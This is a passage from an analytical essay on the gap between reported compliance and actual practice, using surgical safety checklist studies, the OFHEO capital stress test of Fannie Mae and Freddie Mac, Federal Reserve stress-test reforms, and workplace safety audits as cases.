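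*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight cities, including Toronto, Seattle, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. It compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 who had surgery afterward. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. Each hospital had a local investigator leading the project and support from its management, and the lead researchers visited every site.

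The study had no control group, and its overall results hid differences between hospitals. Deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% in the four hospitals in poorer countries, but from 0.9% to 0.6% in the four in rich countries, a drop that could easily have been chance. It is also unclear how the checklist produced the improvement. Haynes and colleagues tracked six of the safety steps and found that the share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. But at one hospital in a rich country, that share stayed at 94%, and the complication rate still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%.

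The introductions and briefings, which nobody measured, may have made the difference at that hospital. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were part of a study (the Hawthorne effect). The results were the same whether or not a data collector was in the operating room, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation, because a team can know about a study without being observed.

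### What happened in Ontario

Britain's National Health Service started a national checklist program within weeks of the study's publication. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to publicly report the share of operations in which they used a checklist.

Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, contacted all 133 surgical hospitals in the province to find out when each had started using a checklist, and could analyze 101. For each hospital, they compared outcomes in a three-month period ending three months before it introduced the checklist with outcomes in a three-month period starting three months after. They took the outcomes from administrative health records and adjusted for age, sex, other illnesses, type of procedure and several other factors.

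| | Before | After | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 109,341 | 106,370 | |
| Adjusted risk of death | 0.71% | 0.65% | 0.91 (0.80 to 1.03) |
| Adjusted risk of complications | 3.86% | 3.82% | 0.97 (0.90 to 1.03) |

No hospital had a statistically significant change in deaths. Of the 101 hospitals, six had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more. Chance alone would produce about five such changes. Unplanned returns to the operating room fell from 1.94% to 1.78%, but blood clots in the deep veins and prolonged ventilator use became slightly more common.

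Reported compliance was high. Across the province it was 92% in April to June 2010 and never below 98% after that. Almost all of the 97 large community hospitals reported 99% or 100% for the first half of 2013. The provincial figures for 2010 overlap with the study's last follow-up period, but the 2013 figures are from about two years after it.

If the reports are accurate, this is means-ends decoupling, since the hospitals followed the rule and patients were hardly any safer. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues' (2014) reply to their critics, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, gave reasons to expect this result. Accreditors had long required Ontario's hospitals to mark the surgical site and verify the patient's identity, and North American hospitals had monitored oxygen during surgery for decades. If a checklist requires what staff already do, they can comply perfectly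 without changing anything. The claimed halving of deaths was also suspiciously large, because earlier research, whose lead author was Gawande, one of the checklist's developers, suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of operative deaths.

PSNet, a patient safety website run by a US government agency, raised the possibility that there was little left to prevent, because Ontario's death and complication rates before the checklist were already about as low as the rates earlier studies had reached with it. But the comparison is misleading, because 61% of Ontario's patients had surgery without being admitted to hospital, compared with about 10% in the WHO study. Among Ontario's inpatients, the risk of death before the checklist was 1.71%, higher than the WHO study's starting rate of 1.5%, though Ontario also counted deaths after discharge. The inpatient risk fell to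 1.58% after the checklist was introduced, again not a significant change.

### What the confidence interval excludes

An odds ratio below 1 means that fewer patients died after hospitals introduced the checklist. Death after surgery is rare, so the odds ratio is almost the same as the risk of death after the introduction divided by the risk before it. Ontario's confidence interval of 0.80 to 1.03 is therefore compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in deaths to a 3% increase.

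If the death rate had stayed the same, about 755 patients would have died in the 106,370 later procedures. The best estimate is a 9% reduction, or 68 fewer deaths in three months, with a confidence interval from 151 fewer to 23 more. The WHO study's result corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.53, a much larger reduction than any in this interval. The interval does include the 18% reduction in a program at American veterans' hospitals that combined the checklist with a day of team training.

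In *When checklists work and when they don't*, Gawande objected that the Ontario study was too small to tell whether the fall in deaths was real. Urbach and colleagues had written that a lack of statistical power could not explain why they failed to reproduce the earlier results, since they had more than 200,000 procedures. Both points are correct, but they concern effects of different sizes. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a study needs about 6,600 patients in each group to detect a halving of a 0.71% death rate, and the Ontario study had 16 times that many. Detecting a fall from 0.71% to 0.65% requires about 294,000 in each group, nearly three times what the study had.

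The study is therefore good evidence that introducing the checklist did not halve deaths in Ontario, but it is weak evidence that the checklist prevented no deaths. Preventing 68 deaths in three months would be an excellent result for a one-page checklist. The result for complications is more discouraging, because even the favorable end of the interval is a 10% reduction, compared with 36% in the WHO study. However, as Urbach and colleagues acknowledge, administrative records do not measure complications reliably. The intervals also account only for chance, not for other changes in Ontario's hospitals between the two periods.

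### Whether surgical teams used the checklist

The surgeon Lucian Leape, a pioneer of patient safety research, rejected the compliance figures in an editorial published alongside the study. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes his main argument, that some surgeons resist the checklist even in successful hospitals and that, where it is compulsory, whoever keeps the records "will ensure that all boxes are ticked". Leape wrote that the checklist probably failed because it "was not actually used". He also noted that 90% of the hospitals that supplied a copy of their checklist had left the standard version unmodified, and took this as a sign that staff had never worked together to adapt it.

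If Leape is right, Ontario is a case of policy-practice decoupling. Gawande made the same point by comparing the study to a drug trial in which nobody checks whether the patients took the drug.

The suspicion is reasonable given how Ontario gathered its figures. A designated coordinator, often a nurse in the operating room, recorded whether the team had completed the checklist, and the ministry published each hospital's score. A nurse who recorded that a surgeon had skipped it would have been reporting on a senior colleague and lowering the hospital's public score. But neither Leape nor Gawande had observed what teams in Ontario did, and both had reasons to want the checklist to work. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), Leape admitted to "a very strong bias" in favor of checklists and recalled thinking at first that something must be wrong with the study.

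Studies that observed operations directly show how far records can depart from practice. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared electronic checklist records with video and sound recordings of 45 gynecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital. A nurse ticked off the hospital's own 28-item version of the checklist on a computer. On average, the electronic records listed 89% of the items as completed, while the recordings showed that teams had completed 47%.

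For some items the gap was much wider. According to the records, team members introduced themselves in 96% of operations, but the recordings showed introductions in 7%. The records showed teams discussing the risk of heavy blood loss in 69% of operations, but the recordings showed this in only 4%. Every team confirmed the patient's identity, though the records for the first pause showed this in only 87% of cases, so some of the errors were probably careless clicking. The pause before the incision typically lasted about 40 seconds.

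The figure of 47% partly reflects strict scoring. Møller and colleagues counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time. Staff did check the pulse oximeter and the anesthesia machine, but usually silently, so these checks nearly always counted as missed. They counted sponges and instruments aloud in every operation, but often too early, and received credit in only 42% of the operations that had a final pause. Staff had therefore taken some of the steps that were scored as missed, but had not discussed them at the right time. How much this matters depends on whether the checklist works by ensuring that staff take the steps or by getting them to talk, and the WHO study left that question open.

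Ontario's hospitals reported whether a team had used the three-part checklist, not how many items it had covered. In the Danish study, teams in one Copenhagen operating room held all three pauses in 80% of operations but completed only 47% of the items. A hospital could therefore report a high rate in good faith even if its teams skipped much of the checklist. The study took place more than ten years after Ontario's hospitals adopted their checklists, and in a different country, so its 47% is not an estimate of how many items Ontario's teams completed.

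Larger studies found similar gaps. For *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (2015), Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues had operating room staff discreetly observe 854 operations in ten hospitals. In a survey, more than 90% of responding hospitals in the state had reported adopting the checklist. Teams verified the correct patient and procedure at least 95% of the time, but introduced themselves in only 30% of operations and discussed expected blood loss in 19%. For *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013), Pickering and colleagues watched 294 British operations. Hospital audits there put checklist use at 95%, according to Biffl and colleagues, but teams communicated all the required information in only 55% of cases. Turley and Brindle's *Mining the Gap* (2026) discusses a recent study of a Belgian surgical team whose reported use also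 exceeded its observed use.

Urbach was also part of the Toronto-based team behind *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues, 2014), which supports the critics. The team interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anesthetists and found that surgical teams went through the checklist inconsistently and that records often wrongly showed it as complete. Interviews cannot establish how often this happened, but they make a true completion rate of 98% hard to believe.

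### Whether poor use explains the result

Even if Ontario's teams skipped much of the checklist, using it properly might not have saved lives. Teams in the WHO study also used it imperfectly. After its introduction, they still missed at least one of the six measured steps for 43% of patients, yet deaths fell by almost half. Poor use can explain the contrast with Ontario only if teams there did considerably worse, or if the WHO study overstated the benefit.

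Urbach and colleagues looked for signs that enthusiasm mattered by comparing early adopters of the checklist, which they reasoned were probably keener on it, with late adopters. The early adopters did no better. Of the 101 hospitals, 97 also said they had used an educational program or some other special measure to introduce the checklist, though the province required no formal team training. These findings are weak evidence against Leape's argument, because early adoption is a crude sign of enthusiasm and an educational program may consist only of a slide presentation.

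A Dutch hospital measured the benefit of proper use by comparing patients whose teams completed the checklist with patients whose teams didn't. Teams completed the whole checklist in 39% of operations. Compared with patients before the checklist, the odds of death were 77% lower when the team completed it and 57% higher when the team skipped it. But teams tended to skip it in emergencies and with very sick patients, who were more likely to die anyway. Urbach and colleagues think this probably explains much of the apparent harm of skipping the checklist. It also makes completed checklists look more effective than they are.

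### Scotland and the pooled evidence

Scotland introduced the checklist more slowly than Ontario did and with far more support. From 2008 to 2010, a national patient safety program trained staff, allowed local variations, and displayed charts of checklist use in the operating areas. Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues, in *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland*, followed 6.8 million hospital admissions with an operation between 2000 and 2014. The hospital death rate fell from 0.76% to 0.46%. If the slow decline before 2008 had continued, the rate in 2014 would have been 0.72%, so deaths were about 37% lower than expected. The death rate did not fall in the same way among patients who had no operation, so a general improvement in hospital care is an unlikely explanation.

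Other changes in surgery may also explain the improvement. The checklist was one part of a broader program, though the only part aimed specifically at surgical patients. Ramsay and colleagues, who include Haynes and Gawande, did not assess how faithfully teams used it, and they acknowledge that their data cannot establish a cause. The Scottish evidence therefore has the same gap as Ontario's, although outcomes in Scotland improved. Without a measure of what teams did, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the checklist and how much from the accompanying training and attention.

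The two results also conflict less than they seem to. While Scotland was introducing the checklist, its surgical death rate fell by about 0.07 percentage points a year. Ontario's fell by 0.06 points between two study periods whose midpoints are nine months apart. At Scotland's pace, it would have fallen by about 0.05. The patients differ, and Ontario's fall may be chance or part of an older trend. But a Scottish study that stopped after nine months might well have found a disappointing result too, which supports Leape and Gawande's complaint that Ontario's researchers looked too early.

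The available studies, taken together, suggest that the checklist helps but do not establish it. In *Safety of surgery*, González Mariño (2024) examined three meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of earlier ones). In these, the checklist was associated with 23% to 25% fewer deaths, slightly more than the largest reduction compatible with Ontario's result. González Mariño rated confidence in all three as "critically low", partly because they dealt poorly with the risk that researchers leave unsuccessful results unpublished. Most of the underlying studies were observational, and combining them does not remove a bias they share. One of the meta-analyses found that complications fell most where staff complied best with the care the checklist covers. This fits Leape's view, but well-run hospitals may both comply better and improve faster for other reasons.

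Counting favorable studies is even less informative. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, 2024) reports that deaths fell in 12 of 13 studies. The twelve apparently include Ontario, since the one exception seems to be a Swiss study in which deaths rose. The review also covers a longer study at Auckland City Hospital, one of the eight hospitals in the WHO study. Patients' outcomes at Auckland had been improving since 2004, years before the checklist was introduced there. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the continuation of that trend would look like an effect of the checklist.

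### Three explanations for one result

Suppose Ontario's 9% reduction in deaths was real and the checklist caused it. Very different combinations of fidelity and efficacy would produce the same figure, as with the two tank tests. The combinations below are hypothetical and assume that completing half the checklist gives half the benefit.

| Share of the checklist carried out | Reduction in deaths if carried out in full | Resulting reduction | Most promising remedy |
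|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 9% | 9% | A better checklist |
| 47% | 19% | 9% | Improving both the checklist and its use |
| 18% | 50% | 9% | Training and supervision |

The top row uses the level of checklist use that the hospitals reported, the middle row uses the Copenhagen figure, and the bottom row assumes the checklist is about as effective as it appeared to be in the WHO study. A larger study would not show which row is right. Even if data from ten million operations put the reduction in deaths at exactly 9.0%, all three rows would still fit. A true reduction of zero would also be ambiguous, because it could mean either that the checklist didn't work or that staff didn't use it.

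Independent observation of practice distinguishes these cases, and it is more informative when it finds high compliance. If observers had found Ontario's teams carrying out nearly every item, Leape's explanation would have failed, and the small effect would have counted against the checklist itself. If they had found teams skipping most items, the province would have had clear proof of policy-practice decoupling but still would not have known whether the checklist worked. To find out, it would have had to improve compliance and then count deaths again, preferably introducing the training in some hospitals before others to allow a comparison.

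This kind of observation is not especially difficult. The ten Colorado hospitals each finished their share of the 854 observations within six weeks, using their own staff and a standard form.

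## The capital stress test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing

Compliance with a capital rule is easier to establish than faithful use of the surgical checklist, which nobody observed closely enough in Ontario to judge. It means comparing the capital a firm has with the capital the rule requires. From 2002 to 2008, a US regulator made this comparison every quarter for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two firms at the center of American housing finance, and both passed every time until the government had to rescue them.

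### The two firms and their capital

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders, or guarantee them so that investors still get their money if the borrower stops paying. They charged about 0.2% of the loan balance a year for a guarantee. In mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans. Investors assumed that the government would back both firms and therefore lent to them at low interest rates.

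A firm's capital is the difference between what it owns and what it owes. Losses reduce it, and when it is gone the firm is insolvent. In 1992 Congress set the minimum capital for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac at 2.5% of the assets on their own books plus 0.45% of the mortgages they only guaranteed. Fixed percentages treat safe and risky loans alike, so the same law called for a second requirement based on a stress test, a calculation of how much a firm would lose in a hypothetical crisis. The law also created a regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to design and run the test.

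OFHEO took almost ten years to finish the rule, which took effect in the third quarter of 2002. Reviewers called it state of the art. The economists Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag concluded that if the firms met the standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero".

### From loan records to a capital requirement

Each firm had to hold enough capital to stay solvent through ten years of bad conditions, plus another 30% to cover failures of management and operations. To define bad conditions, the law required OFHEO to find the worst losses on loans made over at least two consecutive years in neighboring states that together had at least 5% of the US population. OFHEO chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984, of which 14.9% defaulted within ten years. In the test, house prices everywhere therefore followed the path they had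 taken in that part of the country from 1984 to 1993. The law also prescribed two paths for interest rates, a steep rise and a steep fall.

The calculation had four steps.

1. OFHEO took a 10% sample of the firms' past loans and estimated how a loan's characteristics affected the borrower's chance of defaulting or repaying early. The characteristics included the loan's age, its size relative to the value of the house, and the probability that the borrower now owed more than the house was worth.
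2. It adjusted the model so that it roughly reproduced the losses on the 1983 and 1984 loans.
3. Each quarter, it applied the model to the loans the firm had at the time and projected defaults and early repayments for the next 40 quarters.
4. It added up the fees from borrowers who kept paying, subtracted the losses on those who defaulted, and converted the result to present value. The interest-rate path that produced the larger loss determined the requirement.

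The model in the first step has a standard form. For each loan and quarter,

P(default) = e^*d* ÷ (1 + e^*d* + e^*r*),

where *d* is a score for default and *r* a score for early repayment. Each score is a weighted sum of the loan's characteristics, and the weights come from the behavior of past borrowers. If borrowers change and the weights do not, the forecast will be wrong however accurate the loan records are.

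*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) illustrates the last two steps with four loans totaling $510,000 and a test lasting three quarters instead of 40. In one simulated run, one borrower keeps paying, one repays early and two default. The loss is 20% of an $88,400 balance on the first default and 49% of a $126,500 balance on the second. These percentages depend mainly on the house's sale price, the costs of foreclosing and selling, and any mortgage insurance.

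| Quarter | Fees | Losses on defaults | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $179 | $0 | −$179 |
| 2 | $134 | $17,680 | $17,547 |
| 3 | $70 | $61,985 | $61,916 |

At a discount rate of 2% a quarter, the present value of the net loss is

−179 ÷ 1.02 + 17,547 ÷ 1.02² + 61,916 ÷ 1.02³ ≈ $75,000,

or 14.7% of the $510,000. The firm would need that much capital to absorb the loss. In a real portfolio far fewer borrowers default, and the fees from the others can outweigh the losses, in which case the calculated requirement is negative.

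### Twenty-four passes

Both firms reported more capital than the stress test required in all 24 quarters when it applied, usually by a wide margin. From 2003 to 2007, the test required Freddie Mac to hold capital worth less than 2% of its assets, while the fixed percentages, with temporary surcharges, required between 3% and 4.5%. The elaborate test was therefore easier to satisfy, and it never forced either firm to hold more capital.

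At the end of March 2008, with house prices already falling, both firms still had substantially more capital than the test required for surviving a ten-year housing slump. On September 6 the government judged them insolvent and took control of them through conservatorship, a legal arrangement for running a failing firm. They eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

In 2005 OFHEO made Fannie Mae correct irregularities in its accounts. The corrected figures showed that its capital had been below the fixed minimum in 2002 and 2003, and had only just matched the stress test's requirement in 2003. This was a failure of fidelity, since a firm that misstates its capital has not really met a capital rule. But the misstatements cannot explain why both firms passed the stress test in 2007 and 2008, when its requirement was far too low.

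### Why the forecasts were too low

Frame and colleagues focused on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the two firms' business and caused most of their losses. The researchers did not have access to the firms' own loan records, so they used a large commercial dataset that identified which loans the firms held or guaranteed.

They first ran OFHEO's published model with the house prices and interest rates that actually occurred, so that a wrong guess about the economy could not cause any error. For both 2007 and 2008, the model still predicted that around 0.5% of loans would default within two years. The actual share was about 2.0% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008, four to five times the forecast.

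OFHEO had estimated the model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. In data from before 2000, a borrower whose loan exceeded 90% of the house's value was about four times as likely to default as one who had borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, the first borrower was 16 times as likely to default. When Frame and colleagues re-estimated the same model every quarter using the previous seven years of data, its errors after 2006 fell by about half.

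They then added information that OFHEO's model lacked, including credit scores, whether borrowers had documented their income, local unemployment, and house prices by county instead of by region. The new forecast captured the steep rise in defaults in 2006 and 2007 but overestimated defaults in the following years. Unemployment and county prices accounted for most of the improvement. Credit scores and documentation made no significant difference, which is surprising because accounts of the crisis often blame careless lending.

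### What an updated test would have shown

Better forecasts would have mattered only if they changed the capital requirement. Frame and colleagues therefore repeated the stress test with each version of the model and compared the estimated losses with the 0.45% capital that the law already required for guaranteed mortgages. They ran each test with OFHEO's assumed house prices and again with the actual prices after the late 2006 peak.

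| Model | Losses first exceed 0.45%, OFHEO's house prices | Estimated loss at the time of the rescue, OFHEO's house prices | Losses first exceed 0.45%, actual house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.70% | Around the start of 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with added information | Near the end of 2007 | 3.70% | By the third quarter of 2006 |

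The original model would have first shown a problem in the quarter the firms collapsed. Until the beginning of 2008, it projected no net loss on these mortgages, because expected fees exceeded expected losses even in a slump.

Three-quarters of $5.2 trillion is $3.9 trillion, so a loss of 0.51% is about $20 billion, a loss of 1.70% about $66 billion, and a loss of 3.70% about $144 billion. The two firms began 2008 with a combined $71 billion of capital, which also had to cover their other risks. They looked comfortably safe under the original model, but their projected losses under the most complete one were about twice their capital.

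The two-year warning in the bottom right corner of the table depends on hindsight, because nobody in 2006 knew the path prices would take. Frame and colleagues also chose the added information after the crisis, though earlier research supported it. Re-estimating the model required only data that existed at the time, and it would have brought the warning forward by three quarters.

Even if the test had detected the danger in late 2007, OFHEO might not have been able to prevent much of the harm. To enforce a sharply higher capital requirement, it would have had to make the firms shrink, raise their fees or sell large amounts of new stock in a falling market. Frame and colleagues point out that this would have made mortgages harder to get and might have deepened the crisis.

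### A scenario milder than events

In OFHEO's scenario, house prices fell by 11% from their peak, but in the crisis they fell by almost 18% nationally. Frame and colleagues think the mild scenario helps to explain why the firms failed despite the test, but does not by itself show that the test was a bad one. A regulator could choose a scenario so extreme that no firm which passed would ever fail, but holding that much capital might cost more than the added stability is worth. A national fall as large as the one in the crisis had no precedent in the available price records, and the credit rating agencies did not expect it either.

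A fairer standard is whether the test correctly estimated losses under the conditions it was given. It also failed by that standard, because the original model badly underpredicted defaults even with the true house prices. A supervisor who chose a harsher scenario but kept the old weights would have been warned in the fourth quarter of 2007, no earlier than one who kept the mild scenario and updated the weights.

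Frame and colleagues criticize the scenario for having house prices rise by 2% over the first ten quarters before they began to fall. Borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan, so the assumed slump came after many of the newest loans had passed their riskiest period.

### Loans the firms had not yet made

The test covered only loans that the firms already held or guaranteed. More than half of their loans that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not have included them. Loans from those two years were also the worst. Using the most complete model, Frame and colleagues estimated that, as of the third quarter of 2008, the loans made in 2006 and 2007 would each lose about 5.6% of their original value, compared with 3.0% for those made in 2005 and 1.4% for 2004.

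This omission limited even the improved versions of the test. Taken literally, their results imply that the firms could have survived the same crash with no capital if it had come two years earlier. Frame and colleagues find that implausible, because lending standards had changed only modestly over those two years.

Leaving out new business was a deliberate choice. Policymakers had debated it in the 1990s, and in 2002 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, advised OFHEO against including it. Including it would have meant guessing how many loans the firms would add and how risky those loans would be, which the GAO called "inherently speculative". The test therefore measured only whether a firm had enough capital for the loans already on its books. A firm could pass and still be heading for insolvency because of the loans it was about to add.

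### Why OFHEO did not update the model

The 1992 law required OFHEO to make the test public, invite comments before adopting it, and describe it in enough detail for anyone with the right data to run it. OFHEO's acting director, Mark Kinsey, told Congress in 1999 that the model "can't be a black box" and that the firms had to be able to anticipate their capital requirements. OFHEO published every equation and parameter in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal.

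This made any material change cumbersome. According to Frame and colleagues, it also weakened OFHEO's incentive to keep improving the model and turned the test into "a compliance exercise". The firms had less reason to invest in their own risk management and could take on risks that the model did not capture well. Publication made it easy to verify compliance with the rule but hard to correct it, much like the conflict between remedies that Wijen describes.

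But the law does not fully explain the neglect. OFHEO issued technical amendments to the rule in December 2006, so it could change the text. Politics probably mattered too. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, while OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, OFHEO's initial 2005 budget required that its director be replaced before it could spend the money. OFHEO's staff had good reason to avoid a change that would raise the firms' capital requirements. Frame and colleagues infer these motives from the agency's circumstances, and their data cannot show how much of the delay was due to the publication rules and how much to fear of the firms' allies.

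Publication also had a benefit. Frame and colleagues could diagnose the failure only because OFHEO had printed the whole model, though they did so years after the rescue. While the test was in force, the firms did not release loan-level records, so outsiders could read the equations but needed a commercial dataset to check whether they still worked.

### Disclosure in later bank stress tests

American regulators returned to stress testing within months of the rescue. In 2009 the Treasury and the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) tested the 19 largest banks. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who worked at the Treasury at the time, recounts the test in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). Ten banks had to raise a total of $75 billion, and nine raised their share privately within six months. Government funds were available to any bank that could not.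 The test led to action because the regulators had decided beforehand what would happen to a bank that fell short.

The Federal Reserve later tested large banks every year with new scenarios and its own models. Since 2020, the results have helped set each bank's stress capital buffer, the capital it must hold above the basic minimum. The buffer reflects how far the bank's capital ratio falls in the test, plus a year of planned dividends. The Federal Reserve described its methods publicly but, unlike OFHEO, did not disclose the full details of its models.

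In December 2024 bank trade associations sued to have the stress test models and scenarios published for comment. The Federal Reserve announced that it would publish them, and it issued the proposals in October 2025. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* lists equations, variables and assumptions among the details to be published. The Federal Reserve would also have to invite comments on the scenarios every year and on any material change to the models.

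Barr cast the only vote against. The September speech had already cited Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as a case in which a test became formulaic and missed growing risks. In a *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr added that banks would object to the parts of a model that raised their requirements but not to those that underestimated risk, so each round of comments would push capital down. Banks might also concentrate their holdings in whatever assets the models treated leniently.

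Some banks had already exploited the tests without seeing the full models. In the late 2010s they bought cheap short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test scenario. The contracts cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars, but they would have become far too expensive to renew once a recession began. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

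Governors Christopher Waller and Stephen Miran argued for publication. Waller (2025) expected it to improve accountability and bring in feedback that would improve the models. Miran (2025) argued that the tests had been obscure from the start and had never faced the scrutiny of public comment. OFHEO's experience is a weak argument against them, because although its equations were public, the process gave nobody a regular occasion to check whether they still fitted the data. A yearly round of comments on the scenarios does provide one, though it does not oblige the Federal Reserve to re-estimate its models.

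The first year of the new process gave both sides some evidence. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) adopted the year's scenarios but kept the banks' existing buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that reflected public comments. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, calling the frozen buffers outdated and a sign that the tests were already stagnating. Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks' total capital fell less in the June test than in any year since the 2020 reform.

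A temporary freeze is very different from OFHEO's neglect, and the models did change in 2026. Barr objected that the changes made the test easier. According to the October statement, the proposed models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. The Federal Reserve said that changes to its model of bank revenue would largely offset this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model would rely on estimates from the banking industry, which would have a reason to make them optimistic. The danger here is that regulators will update the models often but mostly in the banks' favor, which is a different problem from OFHEO's neglect.

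The Federal Reserve adopted the final rules on September 30, 2026, by six votes to one. Bao (2026), writing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that they closely follow the 2025 proposals. From 2028 the Federal Reserve will also base each bank's buffer on the average of its last two test results. It expects the changes to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level.

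Averaging makes it easier for banks to plan, but it delays the response to a sudden danger. If a bank's projected fall in capital jumps from 3% to 5%, the average rises only to 4% in the first year. For Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the re-estimated model's projected losses rose from zero to 1.7% in less than two years. A requirement based partly on the previous year's result would have lagged behind those losses.

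Barr would rather separate the tests from the capital requirements. Ordinary regulation would set the buffers high enough to make up the difference, and the Federal Reserve could then change its models and scenarios quickly without publishing them for comment. The drawback is that a bad result would no longer automatically raise a bank's requirement. Supervisors would have to decide to act on it, and Barr would reserve individual capital orders for exceptional circumstances.

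## Workplace safety audits and the paperwork they correct

Workplace safety auditors usually produce a list of faults for the company to correct, whereas OFHEO's stress test produced one figure that each firm's capital either exceeded or did not. These lists are useful evidence about decoupling because they show whether auditors fault dangerous work or the documents that describe it.

### What an auditor checks

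A safety management system is the set of policies, procedures, records and assigned responsibilities that an organization uses to control hazards. *Culture follows structure*, from HSSIB, England's investigator of patient safety incidents, divides the system into four elements. Safety policy makes named senior people accountable, risk management finds hazards and controls them before anyone is hurt, and safety assurance checks that the controls work. The fourth element, usually called safety promotion, covers training and communication.

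Audits are part of safety assurance. The European Process Safety Centre, an industry body, defines an audit as an independent, systematic examination of how far an organization conforms to defined standards and recognized good practice, aimed at finding improvements. Allford reports a survey of the Centre's members in *The process safety audit*. The large multinationals surveyed gathered evidence by reading documents and watching work, and all but one also interviewed staff. More than half relied entirely on auditors from other sites in their own business.

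Australia's Office of the Federal Safety Commissioner (OFSC) accredits builders for government-funded projects. According to its *Corrective Action Reports and the auditing process* (2023), an auditor reports a minor fault if a company's safety management system falls slightly short of the scheme's criteria, or if the company fails in a minor way to implement that system on site. If the system meets the criteria and the company implements it fully, the auditor can only suggest an "opportunity for improvement", which the company may ignore.

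Under these rules, the company with the solvent tanks would receive a corrective action report if its supervisors signed forms without measuring. If they measured faithfully at the hatch, it would receive at most a suggestion, unless the criteria specified where to hold the meter or required proof that the test worked.

### Safety work and the safety of work

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish "safety work", which is any activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, from "the safety of work", which is the prevention of injury. When someone works inside a tank, filing the gas reading is safety work, and the worker climbing out unharmed is the safety of work.

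Rae and Provan distinguish four kinds of safety work. The examples below apply them to the invented chemical company.

| Kind | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Social | To affirm that the organization values safety | Opening a meeting with a story about a near miss |
| Demonstrated | To prove to outsiders that the organization is safe | Keeping signed forms for the inspector |
| Administrative | To set up and follow rules | Revising the tank-entry procedure |
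| Physical | To change the work environment | Installing a fan that clears the vapor |

In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, a 2020 talk to Australian workplace inspectors, Rae named four things that directly affect safety: the environment, the people nearby, the way the task is done, and the tools. Physical safety work changes one of these directly, while other safety work affects them through a series of steps. For example, many companies write a safe work method statement, which lists the hazards of a job and how to control them. For the statement to prevent an injury, somebody has to read it, that person has to act differently, the change has to alter conditions on the site, and other people have to work differently as a result. If each of these four steps happened half the time (an invented figure), the statement would make a difference in about 6% of cases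 (0.5⁴), even at a company that wrote one for every job.

Rae and Provan also make a stronger claim, that safety work is "primarily a performance rather than goal-directed behavior", by which they mean a performance for an audience. The safety of work is extremely difficult to measure or demonstrate, so organizations offer evidence of their safety work instead. An organization that stopped producing this evidence could not convince stakeholders that it was doing enough, and would eventually be unable to pursue its core business. This argument is close to Meyer and Rowan's account of legitimacy. But Rae and Provan do not conclude that safety work is useless. Rae told the inspectors that "of course, there's a link" between safety work and safety, though it is very hard to show that any particular risk assessment changed anything fundamental.

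The claim is about why organizations do safety work, and it leaves open which kind of decoupling results. Workers may fill in the card for a "Take 5", a short hazard check before a task, without looking at the job, or they may do the check conscientiously but never change how they work as a result. A check that a company adopted purely for show could still prevent injuries.

Provan and Rae describe conditions that favor policy-practice decoupling. Provan argued that when managers and regulators focus on whether work matches the requirements, people simulate compliance and hide how they really work. Inspectors may have little chance of seeing the difference. Rae's example was roadside crews who maintain water systems. Even the company's own staff have to phone the supervisor to find a crew, so nobody can observe what it does when the supervisor is away.

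### How safety professionals spend their time

Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, used the four kinds to classify safety professionals' tasks. They interviewed 12 mid-level and senior safety professionals every month for six months, and a researcher embedded with them spent more than 240 hours observing.

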